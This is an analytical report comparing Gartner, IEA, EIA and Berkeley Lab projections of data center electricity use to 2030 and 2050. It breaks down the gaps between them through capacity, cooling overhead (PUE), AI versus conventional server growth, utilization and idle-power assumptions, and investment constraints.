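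Gartner expects data centers to add at least 753 TWh between 2025 and 2030, while the IEA expects them to add 460 TWh. Gartner's increase is about 64% larger, but its 2030 total is only 27% larger, partly because it starts from a lower 2025 figure. If the IEA had started from Gartner's 447 TWh and kept its own growth rate, its 2030 projection would be 871 TWh, 329 TWh below Gartner's.

The difference in starting points therefore cannot explain why Gartner's 2030 figure is higher. The starting points might differ because Gartner and the IEA define data centers differently or estimate the same equipment differently.

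For the next year or two, the difference between the Gartner and IEA figures is small compared with total electricity demand. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that world consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. Data centers would use 2.3% of the 2027 total on Gartner's forecast and 2.1% on the interpolated IEA figure. The difference is more noticeable in data centers' share of the growth in consumption over those two years, which would be 12% on Gartner's figures and 7% on the IEA's.

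### Capacity, utilization and cooling

Based on the published figures, an assumption that operators will use their equipment more intensively is not a major cause of Gartner's higher figure. The IEA's load factor is 48% in both 2025 and 2030. Gartner's is 49% in 2025 and at least 47% in 2030.

The IEA and Gartner differ in how much equipment they expect. In the IEA's Base Case, installed capacity, including cooling, rises from 114 GW in 2025 to 226 GW in 2030, an increase of 112 GW. Gartner's figure rises from 104 GW to 290 GW, an increase of 186 GW. Gartner's increase in capacity is 66% larger than the IEA's, and its increase in energy use is larger by almost the same proportion. Although it is unclear exactly what Gartner's gigawatts measure, Gartner is forecasting more equipment or more powerful equipment, rather than heavier use of each machine.

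Both totals include cooling, so scope is not the main reason for the gap either. But the IEA and Gartner may expect cooling and other overhead to need different amounts of electricity. The IEA expects average PUE to improve from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030, as efficient buildings make up more of the total. If PUE stayed at 1.38, the same computing equipment would bring the Base Case total to 1,010 TWh, and the extra 65 TWh is about a quarter of the gap with Gartner.

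It is unclear whether Gartner expects a similar improvement. In its forecast, the ratio of total consumption to server consumption barely falls by 2027, but faster growth in networking could be offsetting more efficient cooling. Cooling may therefore explain part of the gap, but the evidence is indirect.

### AI servers and AI-focused data centers

Gartner's figure for AI electricity use in 2025 is 95 TWh and the IEA's is roughly 150 TWh, but only the IEA's includes cooling. If cooling and other infrastructure add the same proportion to the electricity use of AI-optimized servers as they do for servers overall, Gartner's comparable figure is 95 × 1.55 = 147 TWh, which nearly matches the IEA's.

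The match could be partly luck. If AI servers are mostly in efficient buildings, where supporting equipment adds only 30% to their electricity use, Gartner's figure would be 124 TWh. The categories also do not cover exactly the same machines, since AI-focused data centers can contain conventional servers and other data centers can contain AI servers.

Comparing servers alone gives a similar result. The IEA estimated that servers with accelerators used 15% of data center electricity in 2024, or about 62 TWh. If their consumption grew by 50% in 2025, as it did at AI-focused data centers, they used about 93 TWh that year, close to Gartner's 95 TWh. Both comparisons suggest that Gartner and the IEA have similar estimates of how much electricity AI uses now.

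Gartner expects AI's electricity consumption to grow faster than the IEA does. It forecasts that AI-optimized servers will use 258 TWh in 2027, up from 95 TWh in 2025, a 2.7-fold increase in two years. The IEA projects that consumption by AI-focused data centers will take five years to slightly more than triple. Cooling cannot explain this difference in growth unless its share of consumption changes dramatically.

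The 2030 comparison also requires assuming what share of Gartner's 1,200 TWh goes to AI-optimized servers. The table uses both 44%, the share in Gartner's previous forecast, and 50%, close to the share Tom's Hardware reports. To account for cooling and other infrastructure, it increases Gartner's figures for AI and conventional servers by the same proportion. The 2025 figures use the 2025 ratio, and the 2030 figures use the 2027 ratio.

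| Electricity use (TWh) | Gartner, 2025 | IEA, 2025 | Gartner, 2030 | IEA, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with supporting equipment | 147 | about 150 | 810 to 920 | about 465 |
| Everything else | 300 | about 335 | 280 to 390 | about 480 |
| Total | 447 | 485 | 1,200 | 945 |

On these estimates, Gartner's 2030 forecast is at least 340 TWh higher than the IEA's for AI and at least 90 TWh lower for everything else, so the two differ more on AI than on the total. The gap on AI does not depend entirely on the assumption about cooling. Gartner's AI-optimized servers alone would use about 530 TWh, or 44% of its total, which is more than the IEA projects for AI-focused data centers including cooling.

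Definitions could still explain some of the difference within the AI category. If many AI servers operate in ordinary data centers, the IEA would count them under "everything else." That would affect how each organization divides its total, but it would not explain a difference between the totals, because both include AI servers wherever they are.

The simplified example of accelerator shipments can only illustrate how much more growth Gartner's forecast might require than the IEA's Base Case. In Gartner's forecast, electricity use by AI-optimized servers rises to at least 5.6 times its 2025 level by 2030. With the same lifetimes and power draw per chip, shipments would have to grow by about 38% a year and reach five times their 2025 level, compared with 2.2 times in the IEA's Base Case. Shipments could grow more slowly if each chip drew more power, which has been the trend.

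The example also helps explain why the two forecasts can be close in 2026 but far apart in 2030. If shipments grow by 38% a year instead of 17%, the number of accelerators in operation is only 6% higher after one year, but 77% higher after five.

### Conventional servers

Gartner expects electricity use by conventional servers to grow by 1.2% in 2026 and 2.4% in 2027. In its 2025 report, the IEA projected that it would grow by 9% a year from 2024 to 2030. The IEA did not update that rate in April 2026, but consumption outside AI-focused data centers still grows by about 7.5% a year in its Base Case.

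This disagreement lowers Gartner's total. Conventional servers would use about 215 TWh in 2030 if their consumption grew by 2.4% a year after 2027, compared with 297 TWh if it had grown by 9% a year from Gartner's 2025 figure. Including supporting equipment, the difference is about 125 TWh. Adding that to Gartner's 2030 forecast would bring it to over 1,325 TWh and make the gap with the IEA about 50% larger.

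The two organizations also divide the growth differently. In the IEA's 2025 report, servers with accelerators account for almost half of the increase to 2030, conventional servers for around 20%, and storage, networking, cooling and other infrastructure for the remaining 30%. In Gartner's forecast for 2025 to 2027, AI-optimized servers account for 64% of the increase, conventional servers for 3%, and cooling and other infrastructure for 33%. Although the periods differ, the shares for supporting equipment are similar. The main difference is in the split between the two kinds of servers.

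Neither organization has explained this difference publicly. Gartner may expect companies to move work from conventional servers to AI-optimized ones, or to replace old servers with more efficient models. It may also classify some servers as AI-optimized that the IEA would call conventional because they have no accelerators. In that case, Gartner's forecast would show faster growth for AI servers and slower growth for conventional ones even if both organizations expected the same machines to be in use.

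Company-run (enterprise) data centers may also be part of the explanation. In the IEA's Base Case, their electricity use rises by 85% between 2025 and 2030. Much of that growth could come from conventional computing, which would be hard to reconcile with Gartner's nearly flat forecast for conventional servers. This is a guess, because the IEA does not divide the enterprise figure by type of server.

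### Bottlenecks and investment

The IEA's Base Case explicitly allows for bottlenecks, such as shortages of memory chips and long waits for grid connections. Spencer and Singh acknowledge that rapid growth in investment and planned projects seems to justify a higher projection. They kept the 2025 report's figure of 945 TWh for 2030 because they judged that financial and physical limits would hold back near-term growth.

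The revision of the Lift-Off Case shows how much this judgment can matter. Its 2030 figure fell by roughly 240 TWh, from about 1,250 TWh to 1,008 TWh, mainly because the IEA came to think that constraints made very fast growth less likely. Gartner's figure is higher than the Base Case by about the same amount, so a more optimistic view of bottlenecks could be enough to produce it.

Tom's Hardware reports that Gartner's forecast makes some allowance for these obstacles. Gartner may think they are less serious than the IEA does, or it may expect so much demand for AI that growth remains fast despite them. Its public figures are compatible with both explanations.

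Gartner and the IEA already differ on growth in 2026 and 2027. Gartner expects data centers to add 118 TWh of electricity use in 2026 and 137 TWh in 2027, about 70% more in each year than the 69 TWh and 79 TWh interpolated from the IEA's projections. The IEA thinks constraints will be tight in those years and sees more room for rapid growth after 2030, once manufacturers and utilities have had time to expand.

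Money is one of the constraints that the IEA considers. Spencer and Singh estimate that the growth they project would require $3.9 trillion of data center investment between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year. If investment rose in proportion to added capacity, Gartner's forecast would require about $6.5 trillion, or $1.3 trillion a year. The largest cloud and data center companies have announced capital spending of $715 billion for 2026, 75% more than in 2025.

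That spending is close to the average the IEA's projection requires, although the figure excludes smaller companies and includes some purchases unrelated to data centers. For Gartner's forecast to hold, annual investment would have to keep rising well above its 2026 level. Spencer and Singh doubt that companies can pay for even the IEA's smaller expansion from their own funds, and they report that investors became more cautious about AI in late 2025. The IEA's projection therefore depends partly on continued support from lenders and shareholders, and Gartner's probably depends on it even more.

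## What does the EIA project for the United States?

Neither of the EIA's two regular outlooks gives a total for electricity use in US data centers. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2026*, released on April 8, has figures for servers but counts their cooling in other categories. The *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) covers national electricity use, with no separate figure for data centers.

The EIA's annual outlook projects that US servers will use between 446 TWh of electricity in 2050, in its Counterfactual Baseline, and 818 TWh, in its High Electricity Demand case. The outlook has nine other cases, which also change some of the baseline's assumptions, and their figures fall within this range.

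### Server electricity use from 2025 to 2050

Servers used an estimated 7% of US commercial electricity in 2025, according to the EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026). The commercial sector includes offices, shops, schools, hospitals and warehouses as well as data centers. It bought 1,493 TWh in 2025, as Disavino reported, so 7% is about 105 TWh. Because the EIA rounds the percentage, the figure could be from 97 to 112 TWh.

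The EIA's commentary focuses on 2050, and the year-by-year results are in separate spreadsheets for each case. The 2030 figures in this table are rough estimates that assume the same percentage growth every year from 2025 to 2050.

| Server electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 2030, estimated | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Baseline | about 105 | about 140 | 446 |
| High Electricity Demand | about 105 | about 160 | 818 |

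The 2030 estimates may well be too low, because they assume growth of 6% to 9% a year and recent growth has been much faster. In the EIA's high case, servers use more than 16 times as much electricity in 2050 as in 2020, so they used about 50 TWh in 2020 and roughly twice that in 2025. If their consumption doubled again by 2030, it would be about 210 TWh.

The two cases are probably also closer together in 2030, so their difference of 372 TWh in 2050 is a poor guide to the uncertainty about 2030. In both of the EIA's cases, commercial electricity use per square foot passes its 2003 record of 14.9 kWh in 2031 or 2032.

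By 2050, servers account for 22% to 33% of electricity use in commercial buildings. Most of the growth is in standalone data centers, which use 581 of the 818 TWh in the high case. Servers in offices, hospitals and other buildings use the other 237 TWh. Server electricity use grows fastest in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, and the West South Central region, which includes Texas.

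The EIA projects that U.S. electricity consumption will grow by 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050, compared with 2.1% a year over the last five years. Consumption grows fastest in the high case, slightly faster than in a case with faster economic growth. Across the cases, servers and electric vehicles together account for 50% to 80% of the increase in demand, but only 10% to 25% of total demand in 2050.

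### How the EIA counts a data center's electricity

The projections for servers come from the part of the National Energy Modeling System that covers commercial buildings. The EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The model projects floor area for 11 types of building in each of nine US regions, starting from a 2018 survey of commercial buildings.
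2. It estimates how much of each service, such as lighting or cooling, those buildings will need.
3. It selects equipment to meet the major needs, based on costs and on assumptions about how building owners choose.
4. It calculates how much electricity and fuel the equipment will use.

The EIA estimates changes in server energy use from the number of servers installed and their average power draw. Both figures come from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, an older edition than the one by Smith and colleagues. The 2018 survey shows which regions and building types have data center rooms. It predates most data center construction for AI, so the EIA's national total may be more reliable than its breakdown by building type.

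Earlier editions of the outlook included servers in a broader category for commercial computing. The 2026 edition is the first to report them separately, but it still divides the rest of a data center's electricity use among categories that cover all commercial buildings.

| Equipment in a data center | EIA category |
|---|---|
| Servers | Data center servers |
| Air conditioning | Space cooling |
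| Fans that move air | Ventilation |
| Lights | Lighting |
| Backup power supplies, transformers and communications equipment | Other uses |

The space cooling category therefore includes both a data center's chillers and a shopping mall's air conditioning. The EIA assumes that data center floor space needs up to 2.9 times as much cooling energy per square foot as other commercial floor space. This ratio can't be used to calculate cooling energy per unit of server electricity.

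Both cases assume the same weather and population, but in 2050 servers use 372 TWh more in the high case than in the baseline, and space cooling uses 84 TWh more. Each extra kilowatt-hour of server use thus comes with about 0.23 kWh of extra cooling. This figure excludes ventilation, storage, networking and losses in power equipment, so it covers only part of the difference between the electricity used by servers and by a whole facility.

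The EIA also assumes that servers draw essentially the same power at every hour of the day. On that assumption, 105 TWh a year is a constant 12 GW, and the 2050 figures are 51 GW in the baseline and 93 GW in the high case. Servers can have a flat load without running at full capacity. For example, a server with a maximum draw of 1,000 watts that always draws 500 watts has a flat load and a load factor of 50%.

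The assumption matters more for the power system than for annual consumption. Constant demand makes fuller use of power plants and lines than demand that rises sharply in the evening. Cooling demand is less even because it peaks around midday. In the EIA's high case, average generation costs rise as companies build more power plants and spend more to operate them.

The model can also lower projected consumption when electricity prices rise, but only slightly for computing. The EIA assumes that a 10% price increase reduces electricity use by computing and office equipment by 0.5%, compared with 2.5% for uses such as lighting. If the same response applies to servers, higher prices would do little to slow the growth the EIA projects.

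### Why the high case is almost twice the baseline

In every case, the EIA assumes that the number of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040 and that buyers increasingly choose servers with more GPUs. The power draw of AI servers also grows exponentially until 2040. The baseline and the high case differ most after 2040.

In the baseline, growth in the number of AI servers slows to a linear trend in 2040, and they make up about 30% of all servers by 2050. In the high case, exponential growth continues and their share exceeds 60%. The total number of servers in 2050 is 60 million in the baseline and 113 million in the high case, which implies about 18 million and 68 million AI servers. The number of conventional servers is almost the same in both cases (about 42 million and 45 million).

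The baseline also assumes that servers become more efficient after 2040, which reduces their average power draw by 10% every three years beyond the historical trend. Three such reductions by 2049 would leave it 27% lower than it would otherwise have been:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

The high case has no such reduction. That difference alone would make power draw per server 37% higher than in the baseline, close to the 40% difference that the EIA gives for AI servers. If the reduction applied equally to all servers, removing it would raise the baseline's 446 TWh to about 610 TWh, almost halfway to the high case. An assumption about efficiency in the 2040s therefore strongly affects the EIA's range, but it does not affect the projections for 2030.

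The EIA's published assumptions do not fully match its results. Its description of the cases lists annual server consumption in 2050 as 800 TWh in the baseline and 1,440 TWh in the high case, while the results give 446 and 818 TWh. The same table shows consumption growing to 8.5 times its 2018 level in the baseline and 15.7 times in the high case. Dividing 446 and 818 TWh by these multiples gives about 52 TWh in 2018 for both cases, which is consistent with about 50 TWh in 2020. Dividing the larger figures gives over 90 TWh, so consumption would have had to fall by almost half in two years. The smaller figures are more plausible, and the EIA uses them in its main narrative and its May analysis.

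The number of servers is also difficult to reconcile with their consumption. In the baseline, 446 TWh divided by 60 million servers is about 7,400 kWh per server, but the same calculation gives 7,200 kWh in the high case. The average should be higher in the high case, because AI servers make up a larger share of the total and use more power than other servers. The same discrepancy appears with the larger consumption figures. The EIA may define the number of servers differently in the two places, or the table may contain an error.

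### Which laws the baseline assumes

In the Counterfactual Baseline, the laws of December 2025 stay in place until 2050. The EIA likens this scenario to an experimental control. Analysts can change one assumption, run the model again and attribute the difference in results to that change.

The baseline is aptly called "counterfactual", since it keeps rules the government has already proposed to repeal. Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* explains that the baseline includes limits on carbon dioxide from power plants that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in April 2024 and proposed to repeal in June 2025. The baseline also keeps 2024 emission standards for cars and trucks, which lead to many more electric vehicles. But it does include the early end of several clean energy and electric vehicle tax credits under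 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law passed in July 2025.

The EIA tests the effect of these rules in separate cases. Without the vehicle standards, battery electric vehicles make up about 18% of cars and other light vehicles in 2050, instead of at least 40%, and total electricity sales are 9% lower than in the baseline. Without the power plant rule, coal provides about 5% of electricity instead of less than 1%. The rules mainly affect total electricity demand, the power plants that supply it, and prices. They don't directly determine how many servers companies install, and computing demand barely responds to prices in the model.

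### How the monthly forecast changed during 2026

The *Short-Term Energy Outlook* is a forecast, like Gartner's, and the EIA revises it every month. The table shows how its figures for total US consumption changed. The August figures come from Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026). The October figures are approximate because they are calculated by applying the growth rates in Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) to the EIA's 2025 total of 4,195 TWh.

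| Edition in 2026 | Total in 2026 (TWh) | Total in 2027 (TWh) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,256 | 4,364 | Disavino |
| February | 4,268 | 4,372 | Disavino |
| April | 4,244 | 4,381 | Disavino |
| May | 4,248 | 4,379 | Disavino |
| June | 4,271 | 4,397 | Disavino |
| July | 4,269 | 4,399 | Disavino |
| August | 4,268 | 4,391 | Oil & Gas Watch |
| September | 4,270 | 4,349 | EIA |
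| October | about 4,290 | about 4,360 | Enerdata |

The EIA's forecast for US electricity consumption in 2027 rose 35 TWh between January and July, then fell 50 TWh by September. In July, the agency expected total consumption to grow by 204 TWh between 2025 and 2027. In September, it expected growth of 154 TWh, about a quarter less. Semafor's *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (2026) reported that the agency lowered its outlook for Texas in August after the state paused data center development. The pause may also explain part of the larger cut in September.

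The latest edition came out on November 10. In its summary, the EIA forecasts that US electricity generation will rise from 4,425 TWh in 2025 to 4,539 TWh in 2026 and 4,595 TWh in 2027. Generation is higher than consumption mainly because power lines lose some electricity. If consumption grows at the same rates as generation, it will be about 4,300 TWh in 2026 and 4,360 TWh in 2027, close to the October forecast.

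The EIA also modeled a scenario in which demand grows faster. Natural gas generation rises by 123 TWh between 2025 and 2027 in that scenario, compared with 29 TWh in the agency's February forecast. The additional 94 TWh is more than half of the growth in total consumption that the EIA was then forecasting for those two years.

### Commercial sales as a sign of data center growth

The EIA includes data centers in the commercial sector, so many analysts look to commercial electricity sales for evidence of data center growth. In September, the EIA forecast that these sales would rise by 49 TWh in 2026, from 1,493 to 1,542 TWh, accounting for most of the 75 TWh increase in total US consumption.

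In February, the EIA expected commercial customers to buy less electricity than households in 2026 (1,520 TWh versus 1,541 TWh), according to Disavino. By September, it expected them to buy 15 TWh more than households.

Much of the increase probably comes from data centers, but the sales figures don't separate them from other commercial customers. Weather also affects commercial sales. The EIA assumes that a 10% increase in cooling degree days, a measure of how hot a year is, raises commercial cooling use by about 11%. It partly attributes record power generation in 2026 to a hot summer. Efficiency gains can offset growth from data centers. If data centers used 30 TWh more in a year while better lighting and equipment saved 10 TWh elsewhere, commercial sales would rise by only 20 TWh.

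Forecast growth rates can also change for reasons that are hard to trace to data centers. Electrical Contractor's *Commercial electricity usage surpasses residential driving increase in U.S. consumption* reported an EIA forecast of 2.2% growth in commercial sales in 2026 and 5.3% in 2027. In October, Enerdata reported the rates as 3.7% and 2.8%. The 2027 rate fell by almost half, but combined growth over the two years fell only from 7.6% to 6.6%, because the EIA now expects more of it in 2026.

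On-site generation can also distort the trend because sales figures exclude it. If an operator runs gas turbines that supply 3 TWh a year to a data center, the data center's consumption rises by 3 TWh but commercial sales stay the same. If the data center later switches to grid power, sales rise by 3 TWh even though the servers use no more electricity than before.

The EIA's total for US consumption includes more than sales. Its September forecasts of residential, commercial and industrial sales in 2026 add up to 4,128 TWh, which is 142 TWh less than total consumption. Most of the difference is probably electricity that businesses generate and use themselves. The difference is close to the roughly 150 TWh that the EIA expects producers outside the electric power sector to generate in 2026. That figure includes power generated by factories, so it doesn't show how much data centers generate.

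On-site generation could affect the annual outlook's projection of how much power data centers buy, but it does not distort the server figures. The EIA projects on-site generation in commercial buildings mainly from its financial return compared with buying electricity, while some data center operators generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The generators in the model are also small. The typical gas turbine has a capacity of 3.3 MW, so a data center that needed 100 MW would require about 30.

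### Why the EIA's figures cannot be set beside Gartner's

No EIA figure is directly comparable with Gartner's 565 TWh for 2026 or its forecast of over 1,200 TWh for 2030. Gartner's totals cover whole data centers worldwide, whereas the EIA publishes figures only for US servers and for all US electricity use. The 818 TWh in the EIA's high case falls between Gartner's two figures, but it is a projection for US servers in 2050.

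The EIA's server figures are most comparable to the sum of Gartner's figures for conventional and AI-optimized servers, which is 288 TWh worldwide in 2025. The EIA's estimate of about 105 TWh for US servers would be 36% of that. Tom's Hardware gives the same percentage for the US share of Gartner's total in 2026, so the EIA's and Gartner's estimates of current use appear compatible.

Gartner and the EIA may disagree more about growth. If servers still accounted for 65% of data center electricity in 2030, as Gartner expects for 2027, they would use about 780 TWh worldwide under its forecast. A US share of 36% would be about 280 TWh. That is twice the estimate for 2030 if the EIA's baseline grows at a steady rate, and well above the 210 TWh that US servers would use if their consumption doubled again in five years. The comparison depends heavily on the US share, which would have to fall to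 27% for Gartner's forecast to match 210 TWh.

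## Why is Berkeley Lab's US estimate for 2030 higher than the IEA's and the EIA's?

Berkeley Lab's latest report, by Smith and colleagues, estimates that US data centers will use 649 TWh of electricity in 2030. The IEA projects 426 TWh. The EIA has no total for data centers, but its server projections are equivalent to roughly 215 to 320 TWh. Berkeley Lab's figure is higher mainly because the lab expects operators to install far more AI computing power by 2030. It also assumes more electricity use for cooling and other overhead than the IEA does.

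Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, which was 4.7% of the country's electricity and 14% more than the year before. They estimate that consumption will grow by 22% in 2025, 29% in 2026, and an average of 21% a year after that, reaching 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030. Their range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh.

The 649 TWh would be 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. These percentages depend on a forecast of total demand from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and imply that the country will use about 5,500 TWh in 2030. If total consumption instead grew from 4,195 TWh in 2025 at the EIA outlook's long-run rates of 0.9% to 1.6% a year, it would reach about 4,400 to 4,500 TWh in 2030, and 649 TWh would be 14% or 15% of it. The terawatt-hour estimate is therefore more useful for comparisons than the percentage.

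### Counting the servers

Smith and colleagues take their shipment figures from IDC. US server shipments rise from 5.9 million in 2024 to 10.6 million in 2030. Accelerator shipments rise faster, from just over 7 million to 19 million. In 2024, 73% of the accelerators were GPUs and 27% were custom AI chips, which companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design for their own use. The split is about the same in 2030.

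Smith and colleagues then convert chips into servers. A server can hold two, four or eight GPUs, or an average of five or six custom chips. They count each unit within a rack separately, so a rack with 72 GPUs counts as 18 servers with four GPUs each. On this basis, shipments of servers with accelerators rise from 1.5 million in 2024 to 4.4 million in 2030.

The number of servers in operation depends on how long they last:

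servers this year = servers last year + shipments this year − shipments L years ago

L is the lifetime in years. Smith and colleagues assume five years for servers with accelerators and 5.7 years for the rest. In 2024, the United States had 30.9 million servers, of which 4.2 million had accelerators. The projection for 2030 is nearly 19 million AI servers and 29.6 million conventional ones.

If accelerated servers last five years, those operating in 2030 will be the ones manufacturers ship from 2026 to 2030. The main shipment data end in the third quarter of 2025, so Berkeley Lab's 2030 figure for AI depends almost entirely on sales forecasts, even though the method starts from real equipment.

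IDC also has to forecast chips that nobody has finished designing. Its analysts treat future high-end GPUs as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a recent chip, and count them by the amount of silicon they contain. They expect the supply of silicon to limit production, so if a future GPU contained twice as much silicon, manufacturers could make only half as many, but each would draw about twice the power. The estimate of electricity use would therefore depend heavily on the total amount of silicon and little on the number of chips made from it.

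### How much electricity one server uses

A server's rated power is the most it could draw with every component at its maximum. AI servers rarely reach it, even when they are busy. Smith and colleagues calculate average power in three steps:

operational power = rated power × operational fraction

idle power = rated power × idle fraction

average power = operational power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

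Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) uses an operational fraction of 70%, and the update keeps that report's methods unless it specifies a change. The researchers found that servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs averaged 74% of their rated power while training AI models. They chose a slightly lower figure because some commercial work is less demanding.

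One of these H100 servers has a rated power of 10.2 kW. It draws 7.14 kW when operating and 2.04 kW when idle, if idle power is 20% of rated power. Suppose it is used for inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer requests, and its utilization is 20%:

average power = 7.14 × 0.2 + 2.04 × 0.8 = 3.06 kW

That is 30% of its rated power, or 26.8 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. It uses more than half of this electricity while idle. The table shows what happens when idle power, utilization or both rise to 30%.

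| Idle power (share of rated power) | Utilization | Average power (share of rated power) | Average power (kW) | Electricity per year (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 3.06 | 26.8 |
| 20% | 30% | 35% | 3.57 | 31.3 |
| 30% | 20% | 38% | 3.88 | 34.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 4.28 | 37.5 |

Raising both to 30% increases the server's electricity use by 40%. Idle power has the larger effect because the server is idle most of the time.

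By the same formula, a training server at 80% utilization averages 60% of its rated power. The earlier averages of 84% for training and 36% for inference were too high for AI servers because they assumed that a busy server draws its full rated power.

The evidence for both assumptions is limited. Smith and colleagues lowered their assumed inference utilization for 2030 to 20%, from 40% in the previous report, after industry experts told them that operators install enough servers for peak demand, which leaves many underused at other times. Several experts agreed on this, but no measurements were available to confirm it.

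Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured an H100 server's idle power at about 18% of its rated power. Some industry experts thought the figure could reach 50% in commercial data centers, where operators may keep servers in a more active state to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip company supported the 20% figure for idle power, though not necessarily for servers that customers have reconfigured. With idle power at 50% and utilization at 20%, the example server would average 54% of its rated power and use 80% more electricity than in the first row of the table.

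Smith and colleagues then apply these averages to every server in the country and add storage, networking and overhead. The table shows the 2030 total by type of equipment, calculated from their published percentages and average PUE.

| Equipment | Electricity use in 2030 (TWh) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 357 | 55% |
| Conventional servers | 68 | 10% |
| Storage and networking | 52 | 8% |
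| Cooling and other overhead | 172 | 26% |
| Total | 649 | 100% |

AI servers make up about 39% of servers but use 84% of server electricity, because they average about 2.1 kW each, compared with 0.26 kW for conventional servers.

### Which assumption matters most

Smith and colleagues test four changes to their Reference Case, which is their central estimate.

| Scenario | Change from the Reference Case | Electricity use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference (TWh) |
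|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and custom AI chips | 578 | −71 |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | +15 |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Servers with accelerators last four years instead of five | 590 | −59 |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilization are both 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +133 |

These results depend most on idle power and utilization. The national increase in AI server electricity is smaller than the 40% in the H100 example because training servers are busy most of the time in both scenarios. Training accounts for about 20% of AI server power in 2030, so average utilization across all AI servers is 32% in the Reference Case and 40% in the High Inference Energy scenario. Average power rises from 36% to 46% of rated power, a 28% increase, the same as Smith and colleagues report.

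Shortening the lifetime of AI servers from five years to four reduces the number in use in 2030 by about 15%, from nearly 19 million to 16 million. The reduction would be 20% if shipments were the same every year, but shipments are growing, and the servers that retire early are from 2026, the year with the fewest shipments of the five.

The ranking also depends on how much each scenario changes its assumptions. The High Inference Energy scenario raises two assumptions by half, while the Consolidated Deployment scenario cuts shipments by only 15%. That cut lowers demand by 71 TWh, so all the accelerators account for about 473 TWh (71 ÷ 0.15), including their share of overhead. Halving shipments would reduce the 2030 total by about 237 TWh, to 412 TWh, slightly below the IEA's projection.

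A revision of that size is conceivable, since IDC's recent forecasts of US accelerator shipments in 2030 are as much as 50% lower than its earlier ones. Electricity use would not necessarily fall as much, because much of the reduction reflects a move to fewer, more powerful chips, and IDC raised its forecast of revenue from them over the same period. Still, sales forecasts have changed by much more than 15%, and they could be a larger source of error than idle power.

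Smith and colleagues regard their range of 521 to 843 TWh as a stress test, since their assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. However, even the high end includes no more GPUs than the Reference Case, only more custom chips. No scenario includes a technological breakthrough, a major supply chain disruption or a shortage of grid power, so a severe power shortage could push consumption below 521 TWh even if the model's assumptions about servers are correct.

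### Comparison with the IEA

In its 2025 report, the IEA projected that US data center electricity use would rise by around 240 TWh (130%) between 2024 and 2030, to roughly 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues compare their own figure with this total. In Spencer and Singh's newer data tables, the 2030 figure is almost the same, at 426 TWh, up from 183 TWh in 2024 and 224 TWh in 2025.

Berkeley Lab's and the IEA's estimates are close for recent years. Berkeley Lab's figure is 5% higher than the IEA's in 2024, and its growth rate implies about 234 TWh in 2025, 4% more than the IEA's figure. From 2025 to 2030, consumption grows by an average of 23% a year in Berkeley Lab's estimate and 14% in the IEA's. Gartner's worldwide growth rate, at least 21.8% a year, is much closer to Berkeley Lab's.

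The table separates computing equipment from overhead. The figures for Berkeley Lab's computing equipment are its totals divided by its average PUE.

| United States | Berkeley Lab, 2024 | IEA, 2024 | Berkeley Lab, 2030 | IEA, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment (TWh) | 132 | 139 | 477 | 345 |
| PUE | 1.45 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| Total (TWh) | 192 | 183 | 649 | 426 |

Berkeley Lab's total for 2030 is 223 TWh higher than the IEA's. Computing equipment uses 132 TWh more in Berkeley Lab's estimate, which would add 163 TWh to the IEA's total at the IEA's PUE. The remaining 60 TWh, about a quarter of the gap, comes from the higher overhead in the lab's PUE.

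Berkeley Lab's PUE for 2030 may be too high. Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.136 for facilities that serve AI equipment. If all AI servers were in such facilities, they and their overhead would use about 406 TWh. Berkeley Lab's total would then leave 243 TWh for the other 120 TWh of computing and its overhead, a PUE of 2.03. That is higher than the 1.71 that Spencer and Singh project worldwide for company-run data centers, the least efficient type. With a PUE of 1.5 for everything except AI servers, the US total would be about 585 TWh.

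One explanation is that many AI servers are in ordinary buildings with higher overhead. Another is that the model applies the national average PUE to AI servers. The High Inference Energy scenario offers some support for the second explanation. AI servers use about 100 TWh more in that scenario than in the Reference Case, but the total rises by 133 TWh, or about 1.3 kWh for each extra kilowatt-hour the servers use. At a PUE of 1.136, the total would rise by only about 114 TWh.

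### Why the IEA expects less computing equipment

Smith and colleagues say the IEA's 2025 method is broadly consistent with theirs and attribute the different results to assumptions about server and accelerator shipments. The IEA's 2026 update still relies mainly on IDC shipment data from 2024, while Berkeley Lab uses IDC data from late 2025.

Chip shipments grow only slightly faster in Berkeley Lab's estimate than in the IEA's. If US shipments rose at a steady rate from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, they would increase about 2.3-fold between 2025 and 2030. In the IEA's Base Case, worldwide shipments increase 2.2-fold over the same period. The two organizations more likely differ in how much power they expect the new chips to draw, how many they expect the United States to receive, or how they count them.

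Newer chips draw more power. The H100 server in the example has a rated power of about 1.3 kW per GPU, including its share of the other components, compared with 1.8 kW in the Blackwell rack that Spencer and Singh describe. Smith and colleagues updated their power figures to include the latest chips. Spencer and Singh took their server power figures from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, so their figures for new servers may be lower.

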